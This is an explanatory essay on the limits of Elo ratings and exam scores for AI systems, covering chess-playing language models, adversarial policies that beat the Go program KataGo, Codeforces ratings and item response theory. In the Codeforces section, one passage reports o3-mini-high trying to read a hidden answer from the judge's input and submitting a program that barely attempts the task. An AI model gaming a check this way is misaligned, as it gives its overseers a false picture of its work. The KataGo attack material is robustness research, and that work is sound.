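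Chess puzzles are a simpler way to avoid forfeits. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on positions with a single best move according to Stockfish. When it published the test in December 2025, the best of the leading models solved fewer than 40% of the positions. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page later listed Gemini at 51% and the highest score by any model at 79%. The page also ranked Gemini only 38th out of 240 models in overall ability, so Gemini's chess ratings probably understate what newer models can do. A puzzle score measures only how often a model finds the best move, so it counts a slightly inferior move and one that loses the queen as the same failure.

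### QUEEN and its chess network

Bhaskar and colleagues report a rating of 2697 for QUEEN, close to the median of 2730 for grandmasters playing blitz on Lichess. In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol received 2071. QUEEN has about 4 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as the largest models in the comparison.

QUEEN has a great advantage over those models because it contains the neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. Additional layers pass the network's internal representation of the position to SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model, which writes an explanation and recommends a move.

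The researchers first trained these layers with questions about the board, such as which piece is on a given square or where a knight can go. They then trained QUEEN on explanations from GPT-5.6-Sol, which brought it to a rating of 1782. In each of seven further rounds of training, QUEEN analysed the positions after its three most promising moves, another language model merged these analyses into one explanation, and QUEEN learned from the result. Throughout, Stockfish supplied a good move when all three of QUEEN's candidates were poor, and removed explanations that led to worse play.

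To test how much the chess network contributed, the researchers replaced it with a written list of the pieces and their squares, which contained the same information about the position. The version with the list lost all 32 of its games, while the full system had a rating of 1782 at the same stage of training. The version with the list found an acceptable first move in 9.7% of tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9% for the full system. Its published rating of 514 is a placeholder, because the Elo formula gives no finite rating to a player who loses every game.

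The network alone was not enough either. A version with the network but without the questions about the board also lost every game and scored only 1.3% on the puzzles. The language model first had to learn how to use the network's representation.

The version without the network did not go through the seven later rounds, which were expensive, so its final strength is unknown. It might have improved a lot. But the evidence so far suggests that 2697 is the rating of a combined system and is a poor measure of how well a language model can play by itself.

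To test whether QUEEN merely copies the network's preferred move and adds an explanation afterwards, the researchers compared the two on 1,000 positions with at least five moves of almost equal value. QUEEN chose a different move from the network in 54% of them, which rules out simple copying in those positions. But choosing between almost equal moves has little effect on playing strength, so QUEEN could still depend on the network wherever the choice matters.

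Comparing QUEEN's rating with those of grandmasters also requires some caution. Grandmasters' ratings come from many fast games against people, while QUEEN's comes from 32 games against engines. With so few games, its 95% range extends about 160 points on either side.

### Playing well and judging moves

People expect a strong player to recognise a bad move when someone else makes it. In August 2026, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues tested something close to this in *Hallucinations on the Board*. They gave language models 325 position-move pairs and asked them to explain each move as a chess instructor would to an intermediate player. They then split each explanation into small factual claims, such as "the queen attacks the bishop on b4". Another language model, GPT-5.4, checked the claims with chess software.

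Without access to an engine, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 10% of the claims wrong, compared with 21% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 22% for GPT-5.4. Weaker models often placed pieces on the wrong squares or described illegal moves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus mostly described the current position correctly but lost track of it after several moves of analysis.

These percentages are approximate because the automated check was imperfect. It missed 21% of the 29 claims that four experienced players had all confidently marked as wrong.

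The models were much worse at judging whether a move was good. Of 265 clearly good or bad moves, 41 were bad, meaning they reduced the player's winning chances by more than 20 percentage points. Gemini criticised 30 moves, but only nine of them were bad, so it caught 22% of the bad moves. GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, of which five were bad, which is no better than choosing 39 at random.

Gemini plays far better than this suggests. When Bhaskar and colleagues had it choose a move in 1,000 positions from human games, its move lost less than 10 percentage points of winning chances 89% of the time. A chess coach would be very surprised to see a person play that well but praise or ignore most serious mistakes.

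The test may explain part of the contrast. Asking a model to explain a move suggests that the move has a point, and the researchers counted silence about a bad move as a failure to notice it. Most of the bad moves were ones that Maia-2, a later version of Maia, predicted people would play, so they were probably tempting. The two studies used different positions and prompts, and Hebbar and colleagues did not give people the same task. A direct test would ask one model both to choose a move and to judge a bad alternative in the same position.

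Access to an engine greatly changed the results for some models. GPT-5.4 with an engine caught all 41 bad moves and wrongly criticised only two good ones. This doesn't show that it became a better judge of chess, since it could simply report the engine's verdict. Its explanations mentioned 44% of the points that human experts had made about the moves, compared with 45% without the engine.

QUEEN's results support the same conclusion. It outplays GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini by hundreds of rating points, but its explanations scored only 2.8 out of 5 for the correct use of chess concepts, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 3.3 for Gemini. GPT-5.6-Sol was the judge and may have favoured its own explanations, but it also scored Gemini's above QUEEN's.

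## Go programs that outrank champions and lose to a simple strategy

A language model's chess rating can vary with its opponents and the penalty for illegal moves. KataGo, a leading open-source program for the board game Go, has neither problem in normal play. It makes only legal moves, and its estimated rating is far above any person's. Researchers still found a strategy that beats KataGo in almost every game but loses to amateurs.

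In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead. More search, measured in "visits" per move, makes it stronger.

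### How KataGo got a rating of 4500

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated KataGo's strength on a scale where the best human player was then rated 3845. They started with ELF OpenGo, an older program that had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. They assumed ELF would beat the best player at least 90% of the time, which gave it a rating of at least 4245. They then used games between programs to compare ELF with KataGo, and rated the 2022 version of KataGo at about 4500 with 512 visits per move.

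By the Elo formula, the best human player should score about 2% against a program with that rating. But only 20 games link the estimate to human players, and Wang and colleagues point out that the estimate assumes strength against one set of opponents carries over to another.

### Training an opponent to beat one program

The researchers then trained a second program, called the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It started with a random network and played about a million games against fixed copies of KataGo, learning from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early versions of KataGo without search, and the researchers gave it stronger opponents as it improved. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

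An initial adversary won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early under computer scoring rules. A simple restriction on passing stopped it. The researchers then repeated the training against the restricted program and got a second adversary, which wins by capturing stones. The table shows the second adversary's results against KataGo without the restriction.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
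|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits at the last position where it could still win, and it chose a losing move every time.

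The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

### The encirclement on the board

In a typical game, the adversary plays weak moves from the start, and KataGo soon estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%. The adversary then leaves a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary builds a larger ring around KataGo's. It then fills the last liberties of KataGo's ring and captures it, which decides the game.

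KataGo could usually escape until late in this process, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring. Wang and colleagues think even someone who has played for only a few months might find the saving move. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the ring is captured. Its developer, David Wu, suspects that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly as information travels around the ring, which makes the ring look much safer than it is.

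Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The strategy also worked against Leela Zero, another top program.

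### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 Wu began using positions with such rings as the starting point for a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against a repaired version from May 2023, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first was Wu's defence after another year of training. The second put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a winning attack and KataGo then trained against it. The third followed Wu's suggestion that the weakness might come from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. It replaced that network with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

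| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer version | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage is high mainly because the transformer version had little training, although it still played at about the level of top professionals. Its defeats show that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that trains against itself only plays opponents that misjudge the same positions.

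All the attacks in the table capture a ring, with variations that matter little to a person. The researchers also found a "gift" attack that does not involve capturing a ring. In it, KataGo gives up two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board prevents it from capturing back. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

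The nine rounds of training made KataGo harder to exploit but weaker in ordinary play. The 2022 version beat the resulting version in 66% of their games, a lead of about 115 rating points. Someone choosing by rating alone would therefore pick the 2022 version, which loses 97% of its games to the original adversary.

Another design, *ResTNet* (2024), combines both types of network and significantly reduced the original attack's average success rate, which had been 70%, but Tseng and colleagues report that it remains vulnerable. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still cited the attacks on KataGo as a reason to develop programs that can prove whether a group survives. Such proofs are exact, but the study covers only individual problems, not whole games.

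KataGo's project site released stronger networks in March and April 2026. The win rates above are for KataGo versions from May 2024 or earlier, so they do not show how well a newly trained adversary would do today. The original attack is now easy to block, but none of the tested defences has stopped new variants of it.

### Why the rating missed the weakness

Rings of this kind are rare in normal games, and neither professionals nor other programs played to create them. KataGo's current ratings come from about two million games between its own networks. According to the project's site, this may inflate the ratings slightly, and the project uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. But that variety cannot expose a weakness that all the networks share and none of them exploits.

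Adding the adversary to the pool would not solve the problem, because the Elo formula cannot describe the results. The formula places all players on a single line and assumes that the gaps between them add up, as in the example of Anna, Ben and Carl. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, state the general condition. For any three players, the odds of winning must multiply to exactly 1:

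(A's odds against B) × (B's odds against C) × (C's odds against A) = 1

The adversary's odds against KataGo at 4,096 visits are about 36 to 1 in the adversary's favor. If KataGo beats an amateur 99% of the time (99 to 1) and the amateur beats the adversary 75% of the time (3 to 1), the product of the three odds is 36 × 99 × 3, or more than 10,000.

Balduzzi and colleagues also show that Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted total score equals their actual total. If each pair in this example played equally often, the adversary would be rated about 49 points above KataGo, and KataGo about 61 above the amateur, so the weakest Go player of the three would have the highest rating. The ratings would also predict that KataGo beats the amateur only 59% of the time, and that the amateur scores 35% against the adversary instead of 75%.

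Cycles also occur between programs that nobody trained to exploit each other. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with an older program called Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using a "value" network and the other a "policy" network. The percentages are for the program named first.

| Game | Actual win rate | Elo prediction | Extended rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
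| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gets the likely winner wrong in two of the three pairings. The extended rating gives each program two extra numbers, a and b, and adds a₁b₂ − b₁a₂ to the rating difference between players 1 and 2. This term can favour the first program over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Three numbers per program would be expected to fit the results more closely than one, but no rating with a single number per program could have got all three winners right.

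Elo can misrank players even without a cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a player who narrowly beats everyone. Suppose player A wins 55% of games against both B and C, and B wins 95% of games against C. If each pair plays equally often, A averages 55% and B averages 70%, so Elo ranks B higher even though A is favored against both opponents.

Bertrand and colleagues propose a second number, consistency, that measures how reliably a player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. It is different from the c in Regan's model, which concerns moves. The invented program that plays like a master in half its games and throws away the rest would have low consistency. But when every player's consistency is positive, this system still ranks all players in one order, so it cannot describe the cycle with KataGo.

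Human chess is closer to what Elo assumes. Bertrand and colleagues analysed games between strong players on Lichess and found a clear order from best to worst among pairs who had met more than 80 times. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), another study found cycles in human chess data. The two findings are compatible because Bertrand and colleagues looked for the main pattern in the results, which can be an order even if weaker cycles exist.

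### Ordinary and fault-seeking opponents

A defender of the rating can say that it was accurate for the opponents it covered. KataGo did beat professionals and other programs, and the attack did not make it any worse against them. On this view, playing an opponent trained to find faults is a separate test with its own result.

A match in July 2026 supports this. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, but he started each game with a two-stone advantage, according to the Hong Kong newspaper report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報, 2026). Shin had five hours per game and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The Guangzhou newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) puts the advantage at about 17 points and describes a conventional plan in the second game, where Shin chose a long opening sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch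 up.

The best player in the world needed two extra stones to win a short match against a program, while Pelrine could win after giving a program nine. The programs and conditions differed, so the comparison is inexact, but no difference in ordinary skill could explain the gap.

This defence of the rating works only while opponents don't know the strategy. Pelrine needed no special access to the programs he beat, and other people have since used the strategy against several top programs. Once a weakness is public, the rating can stop predicting results against anyone who has learned to exploit it, even though the program has not changed.

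Tseng and colleagues suggest scoring the separate test by the least computing power needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games without using more computing power per move than the program. For a 50% share, this is at most the computing power used to train the program itself, since an identical copy would win half the games. The results in the table show that much less is enough against KataGo, and a better method might find an attack that needs even less.

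### Whether people have similar weaknesses

Comparing KataGo with people is not entirely fair, because the adversary practised against fixed copies of it for about a million games. At ten games a day, a person would need more than 270 years to play that many, and would learn from the defeats. KataGo's network did not change during play, so it could lose to the same strategy again the next day. People may have equally serious weaknesses that are much harder to search for.

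Tseng and colleagues use a narrower standard that avoids part of this problem. They ask whether a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the critical moment without hindsight, would consistently do much better than the program. For the attacks on KataGo, they say that an amateur would choose a correct defence virtually 100% of the time. This shows that people do not share these particular weaknesses, though people may still have others of their own.

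Researchers could look for human weaknesses by training an adversary against a program that imitates people, as Maia does in chess, and then trying the adversary's strategy on real players. If it worked only against the imitation, the weakness would be specific to that program. If it also beat strong players who were seeing it for the first time, researchers could then measure how many games those players needed to find a defence.

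## Programming contest ratings for language models

Competitors in a programming contest all work on the same problems and don't play against each other, so nobody can train an opponent to exploit one of them, the way researchers did with KataGo. A weakness shows up as a kind of problem that the competitor fails to solve.

Developers of language models often quote ratings from Codeforces, a contest website with about 170,000 active users. Contestants write programs to solve algorithmic problems, and the site runs each program on hidden test cases.

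### How contestants set a problem's difficulty

Codeforces uses a version of Elo for many competitors at once. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual formula gives the chance that one contestant finishes above another. Adding up each opponent's chance of finishing above a contestant gives that contestant's expected place, and the rating goes up or down depending on how the actual place compares. According to *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026), a rating of 1600 is in the top 11% of active participants, and 2400, grandmaster level, is in the top 1%.

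After a contest, each problem gets a difficulty rating on the same scale as the contestants' ratings. A problem has a difficulty of 2000 if a contestant rated 2000 has a 50% chance of solving it during the contest. The problem takes the place of the opponent in the Elo formula, as a test question does in the Rasch model.

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, used these difficulties to place language models on the human scale. They collected 584 problems from Codeforces and other leading contests while the contests were under way, before any solutions were online. The Elo formula gives the chance π that a model rated r solves each problem, and the model's rating is the value of r that maximises this total over all the problems it tried:

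Σ [y ln π + (1 − y) ln(1 − π)] − (r − μ)² / (2σ²)

Here y is 1 if the model solved the problem and 0 if it failed. The sum is largest when the formula gives high probabilities to the observed results. The last term reflects a starting assumption that ratings far from a typical value μ are unlikely, with σ setting how far they usually are from μ. It also prevents a model that fails every problem from getting a rating of minus infinity.

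The model o4-mini-high, for example, solved 75% of the problems that involve scanning a list from two positions ("two pointers"), which had an average difficulty of 1777. It solved only 37% of those that need a segment tree, a structure for answering questions about parts of a list, but their average difficulty was 2629. Taking difficulty into account, the model's rating was 1923 on two-pointer problems and 2495 on segment tree problems, so it is much stronger on the type with the lower pass rate. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues criticise CodeElo, an earlier benchmark based on Codeforces, for comparing topics by pass rate alone.

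o4-mini-high received an overall rating of 2116, which put it in the top 1.5% of contestants. It solved 83% of the easy problems (difficulty up to 2000), 53.5% of the medium ones (2000 to 3000) and none of the hard ones (above 3000). A person rated 2116 should solve fewer than 1% of the hard problems, so the model's failure to solve any is not a sign of non-human ability.

The other two percentages suggest that the model failed more easy problems and solved more medium ones than a person with its rating would, although this depends on the actual spread of difficulties. If the easy problems were spread evenly between 800 and 2000 and the medium ones between 2000 and 3000, a person rated 2116 should solve about 94% of the easy problems and 19% of the medium ones. Even if no medium problem were rated above 2500, the figure for medium problems would rise only to 34%.

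### Rejected programs by o3-mini and by people

Programming has no exact counterpart to move-by-move analysis in chess, because the judge accepts or rejects a program without measuring how wrong it is. In the closest equivalent, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues compared 125 rejected submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people with similar ratings. Expert contestants recorded the judge's verdict on each submission, whether the program failed the examples printed with the problem, and whether the fault was in the idea or the code.

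The model made 34 more errors of algorithm logic, where the method is wrong, than the people did. It made 25 fewer errors of implementation logic, where the code fails to carry out the intended method. Its programs rarely crashed, and only people made errors in setting starting values or formatting input and output.

Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 16 between two groups of 125, so both gaps are probably real. But both groups contain only failures, so they show which kinds of errors each side makes, not how often it makes them. Because both totals are fixed at 125, more errors of one kind also mean fewer of the others. The 25 fewer implementation errors are therefore weak evidence that o3-mini writes more reliable code than people do.

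The test conditions may account for some of o3-mini's extra logic errors. People can run a program on the printed examples before they submit it, but o3-mini could not, and its programs failed those examples in 45 more cases than the human ones did. A person with a wrong method will often get a wrong answer on an example and start again before submitting. Nobody knows how many of the 34 extra errors would disappear if the model could also run the examples.

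The researchers analyzed only o3-mini's submissions this way. They say preliminary checks suggest a similar pattern in most other models. One exception in their results is o4-mini-high, which, without tools, produced an unusually large number of programs that did not compile. The researchers suspect it had come to rely on a compiler during training.

### Strong and weak types of problem

Rating a model separately on each type of problem also shows where it tends to make errors. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues divided the types into three groups. Knowledge-heavy problems need established techniques and often long pieces of standard code. Logic-heavy problems need a careful derivation. Observation-heavy problems become short and easy once the contestant notices the key idea.

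Models did well on knowledge-heavy and logic-heavy problems. In combinatorics, segment trees and dynamic programming (which builds an answer from the answers to smaller problems), o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level. Most models had ratings below 1500 on observation-heavy problems such as game theory, and every model except o4-mini-high was below 1500 on problems with many separate cases.

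The rating of o4-mini-high was 2116 overall and 2495 on segment tree problems, but it fell to around 1500 on interactive problems, in which a program must discover hidden information by sending queries to the judge's program. At a difficulty of 2000, the rating formula gives an expected solve rate of 5% for a contestant rated 1500 and 95% for one rated 2495. Using the model's overall rating, the formula gives 66% for both interactive and segment tree problems of that difficulty.

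A related model, o3-mini-high, behaved strangely on an interactive problem from a 2025 championship. In one attempt, it wrote a program that tried to read the hidden answer from the input, which contains the answer only in a special mode for testing other people's solutions. In another, it spent less than a minute on the problem and submitted a program that made a real query only in the simplest case.

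The set contained 21 interactive problems. Given how widely their difficulties vary, the estimation formula implies a standard error of roughly 150 points for a rating near 1500. The drop of about 600 points is too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

The researchers found that people performed more evenly across the types. This is partly because difficulty ratings come from human results, so a greedy problem and a geometry problem with the same rating are equally hard for contestants as a group. Individual people can still have strong and weak subjects. A model's uneven ratings show that problems rank differently in difficulty for the model than for people.

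### Attempts, tools and the choice of contest

The medium setting of the same model, o4-mini-medium, was rated 1793 with one attempt at each problem and 2334 with ten attempts, where one success was enough (pass@10). Repeated attempts can produce a rise of this size without any learning between them. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each of ten independent attempts, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once. The increase from 10% to 65% is equivalent to about 490 rating points.

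Game theory, greedy and case work were among the five problem types where performance improved most. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues explain that contestants can often solve such problems by guessing the conclusion, so more guesses help.

OpenAI reported a much higher rating, 2719, for o4-mini with tools. The table compares the conditions with those of a human contestant.

| | Human contestant | *LiveCodeBench Pro*, one attempt | *LiveCodeBench Pro*, ten attempts | OpenAI's test with tools |
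|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can run code before submitting | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| More than one attempt | Yes, with a penalty for failures before a success | No | Yes, without a penalty | Yes |
| Speed affects the rating | Yes | No | No | Not stated |
| Rating of o4-mini | – | 1793 (medium), 2116 (high) | 2334 (medium) | 2719 |

Human contestants can compile their code, run the examples, and compare a fast solution with a slow but reliable one on small inputs. A model tested without tools can't do any of this, so o4-mini-high's rating of 2116 probably understates what it could do under contest conditions. But human contestants don't get ten attempts without penalty, and the time they take affects their ranking. Ratings that assume a model can type infinitely fast are 200 to 300 points too high, according to Zheng, Cheng and colleagues.

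*LiveCodeBench Pro* attributes most of the remaining gap of nearly 400 points, between 2334 and 2719, to tools. OpenAI's results for two other models suggest a smaller effect. Tools raised gpt-oss-120b by 159 points, from 2463 to 2622, and gpt-oss-20b by 286 points, from 2230 to 2516. Even without tools, o3-mini received 2073 from OpenAI but 1777 in *LiveCodeBench Pro*. Tools therefore probably account for only part of the gap, and differences in reasoning settings or scoring for the rest.

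The order in which a model's programs are submitted can change its rating. Zheng, Dong and colleagues compared submitting a correct program first with submitting all the incorrect programs first. The rating changed by as much as 394 points in one contest. The average change was much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, it rose from 17 points with three programs to 70 with nine.

Other comparisons produced larger differences. Codeforces divides many of its contests by level, from Division 1 for the strongest contestants to Division 4 for beginners. DeepSeek v3.1's rating averaged 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4. In one Division 1 contest, it solved one problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating for that contest by 1,348 points. A rating from a handful of contests can therefore depend more on which contests were chosen than on the model.

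Most models in *LiveCodeBench Pro* had the opposite pattern, with their best ratings in Divisions 3 and 4. The difference may come from the scoring. Zheng, Dong and colleagues ranked models against contestants and submitted the failures first. Many people solve most of an easy contest, so each failure could lower a model's rank by many places. *LiveCodeBench Pro* rates models only on whether they solved each problem.

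Ratings also fell on newer contests. Over a few months, o4-mini-high dropped from above 2300 to around 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues suggest that problem setters may have begun choosing problems that are hard for models, to discourage cheating. If so, the contests had started to target the models' weaknesses, as the adversary that beat KataGo did. Normal changes in contest style could also explain the fall.

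### Contest results in 2026

All the models in *LiveCodeBench Pro*'s original comparison are now far behind the leaders. OpenAI (2025) has since removed o3 and o4-mini from ChatGPT. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* page, which tracks published scores, lists GPT-5 at 2176, Gemini 3 Pro at 2439 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887.

In August 2026 an AI system outscored every contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the leading contest for school students. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) that their system, Ultra-CC, scored 535.4 out of 600. Xu Qiwen of China had the highest human score, 498.27 (Global Times, *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026).

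Ultra-CC worked during the contest, before the problems were public. Like the students, it had two five-hour sessions, no internet access and at most 50 submissions per problem, and it could run its code. These conditions remove most of the objections to the earlier ratings, but the organisers did not supervise the run, and the system used up to 760 graphics processors.

For each problem, the system generated 200 candidate programs, submitted 10, and used the judge's scores to guide the next round. The fifth and last round had 1,000 candidates. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version scored 304 with one program per problem and 502 after five rounds. The Olympiad result is therefore a good guide to what the whole system can do in ten hours, but not to how often the model's first answer is right.

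*Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimates Codeforces ratings between 2700 and 2850 for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All three reached at least 3000 inside a system that tests, attacks and repairs its own code. The paper describes the 12 contests used for these estimates as later than the models' training data. However, the contests are numbered 952 to 963, lower than those held in 2025, so models released in 2026 may have seen the problems.

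GPT-5.4 alone also solved only 40% of 165 problems from another collection, drawn mostly from Codeforces. A person rated 2700 would score that low only if the problems' typical difficulty were about 2770 or higher. The average difficulty in *LiveCodeBench Pro* is 1827.

Models have become much stronger, but it is unclear whether their results have become more even across problem types. None of these 2026 evaluations repeats the ratings by problem type for the leading models or compares their failed programs with those of equally rated people. Li and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's failures into categories such as wrong algorithms and missed edge cases, and their system reduced failures in every category. They did not compare these failures with human ones, so their results don't show whether the remaining errors look more human.

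The best sign that the old pattern has persisted comes from *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes a 30-billion-parameter model. Its developers tested it on 40 Codeforces contests from January to July 2025, with up to eight submissions per problem. It ranked high in some of the hardest contests but remained weak on interactive problems, constructive problems (which ask for an object with given properties), and problems that require guessing and testing a hypothesis. *LiveCodeBench Pro* had found models weak on the first two types a year earlier. However, this is the developers' own summary of one fairly small model, and the leading models may have improved more.

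At the Olympiad, Ultra-CC lost fewer than 65 points in total, less than the value of one problem, so any remaining weakness had little effect on its score. But the contest had only six problems, while *LiveCodeBench Pro* distinguishes 19 types of problem.

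## Questions that are easy for people and hard for models

Exams, like Codeforces, use human results to measure how hard each question is. Test designers try out new questions on hundreds or thousands of people before using them. An examiner can then use a candidate's score to predict their answers to questions that weren't on the exam, because people who solve hard questions can usually solve easier ones on the same subject. The prediction fails for a language model if different questions are hard for it, even if its score was counted correctly.

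### The curve behind a test score

Item response theory is the branch of statistics that many large exams use to turn answers into an ability score (an "item" is a question). The Rasch model, which Regan and Biswas compared with their chess model, is its simplest version. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, use a version with three numbers for each question:

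chance of a correct answer = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

As in the Rasch model, θ is ability and b is difficulty. Discrimination, a, controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The chance that someone with far too little ability guesses correctly is c, which is unrelated to Regan's consistency parameter. For a question with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25, a person has a 34% chance of answering correctly at an ability of −2, 63% at 0 and 91% at 2. Setting a to 1 and c to 0 gives the Rasch model.

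Designers estimate a, b and c from the answers of a trial group. A later candidate's ability is the value of θ that best explains their answers, given those estimates. This only works if the same a, b and c apply to the candidate as to the trial group, as measurement invariance requires. Sühr and colleagues give the formal definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X stands for the answers, ξ for the ability or trait, g for the group, and F for the probability distribution of the answers. The equation means that once an examiner knows a test-taker's ability, knowing their group does not help predict their answers.

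A question breaks this condition if it is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) describes the simplest form, in which the question's difficulty shifts by the same amount at every level of ability. In the Rasch model, raising the difficulty by one unit would lower a 50% chance of success to 27%. Researchers look for such questions by predicting each answer from the test-taker's estimated ability, then checking whether knowing the test-taker's group improves the prediction.

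### The same total from opposite halves

Suppose a test has five easy questions (b = −2) and five hard ones (b = 2). A student answers all the easy questions correctly and none of the hard ones, while a program does the reverse. In the Rasch model, the ability estimate depends only on the number of correct answers, so both get an estimate of 0.

| | Student | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions right | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
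| Hard questions right | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Estimated ability | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of exactly these answers at that ability | 28% | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| Predicted score on ten new easy questions | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Score if the pattern continues | 10 | 0 |
| Predicted score on ten new hard questions | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Score if the pattern continues | 0 | 10 |

The predictions are roughly right for the student and completely wrong for the program. The program's total still predicts its score well on another test with the same mix of easy and hard questions.

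An examiner would see at once from the individual answers that the curve does not fit the program, but could not tell from the total alone. Giving questions different values of *a* would not solve the problem. Two test-takers with the same number of right answers could then get different ability estimates, as Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, but each estimate would still be a single position on a scale of human difficulty.

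### Twenty-one models as students

The program in the example is an extreme case. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in real exams. They treated 21 language models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, as a class of students and fitted a Rasch model to their answers to estimate how difficult each question was for models. They then compared this with how difficult the question was for real students.

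Two rates measure how often question difficulty differs between students and models. The "savant rate" is the share of the third of questions hardest for students that more than 90% of the models (at least 19 of the 21) solved. The "brittleness rate" is the share of the third easiest for students that fewer than half of the models solved.

| Exam | Questions | Correlation of model and student difficulty | All questions solved by over 90% of models | Savant rate | Brittleness rate |
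|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

(The SAT is a US college admission test.)

On the medical exam, questions that were hard for students were barely harder for the models. Nearly all the models solved 70% of the third that students found hardest, compared with 76% of all the questions. In mathematics, the third that people found hardest was also harder for the models, so the difficulty rankings for people and models partly match.

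The brittleness rates are close to zero, so the models as a group did not fail the questions that students find easy. This is evidence against the idea that exam scores generally hide elementary failures. However, a question counts as brittle only if most of the models fail it. If each model failed a different 5% of the easy questions, the rate would still be zero, even though every model would be making mistakes that a good student would not.

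The low correlations are also partly a ceiling effect. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) explains that difficulty estimates become unreliable when nearly all test-takers answer correctly. On the medical exam, three-quarters of the questions gave almost no information about which were harder for the models. The correlation of 0.13 therefore does not show that the questions' order of difficulty is completely different for models than for people.

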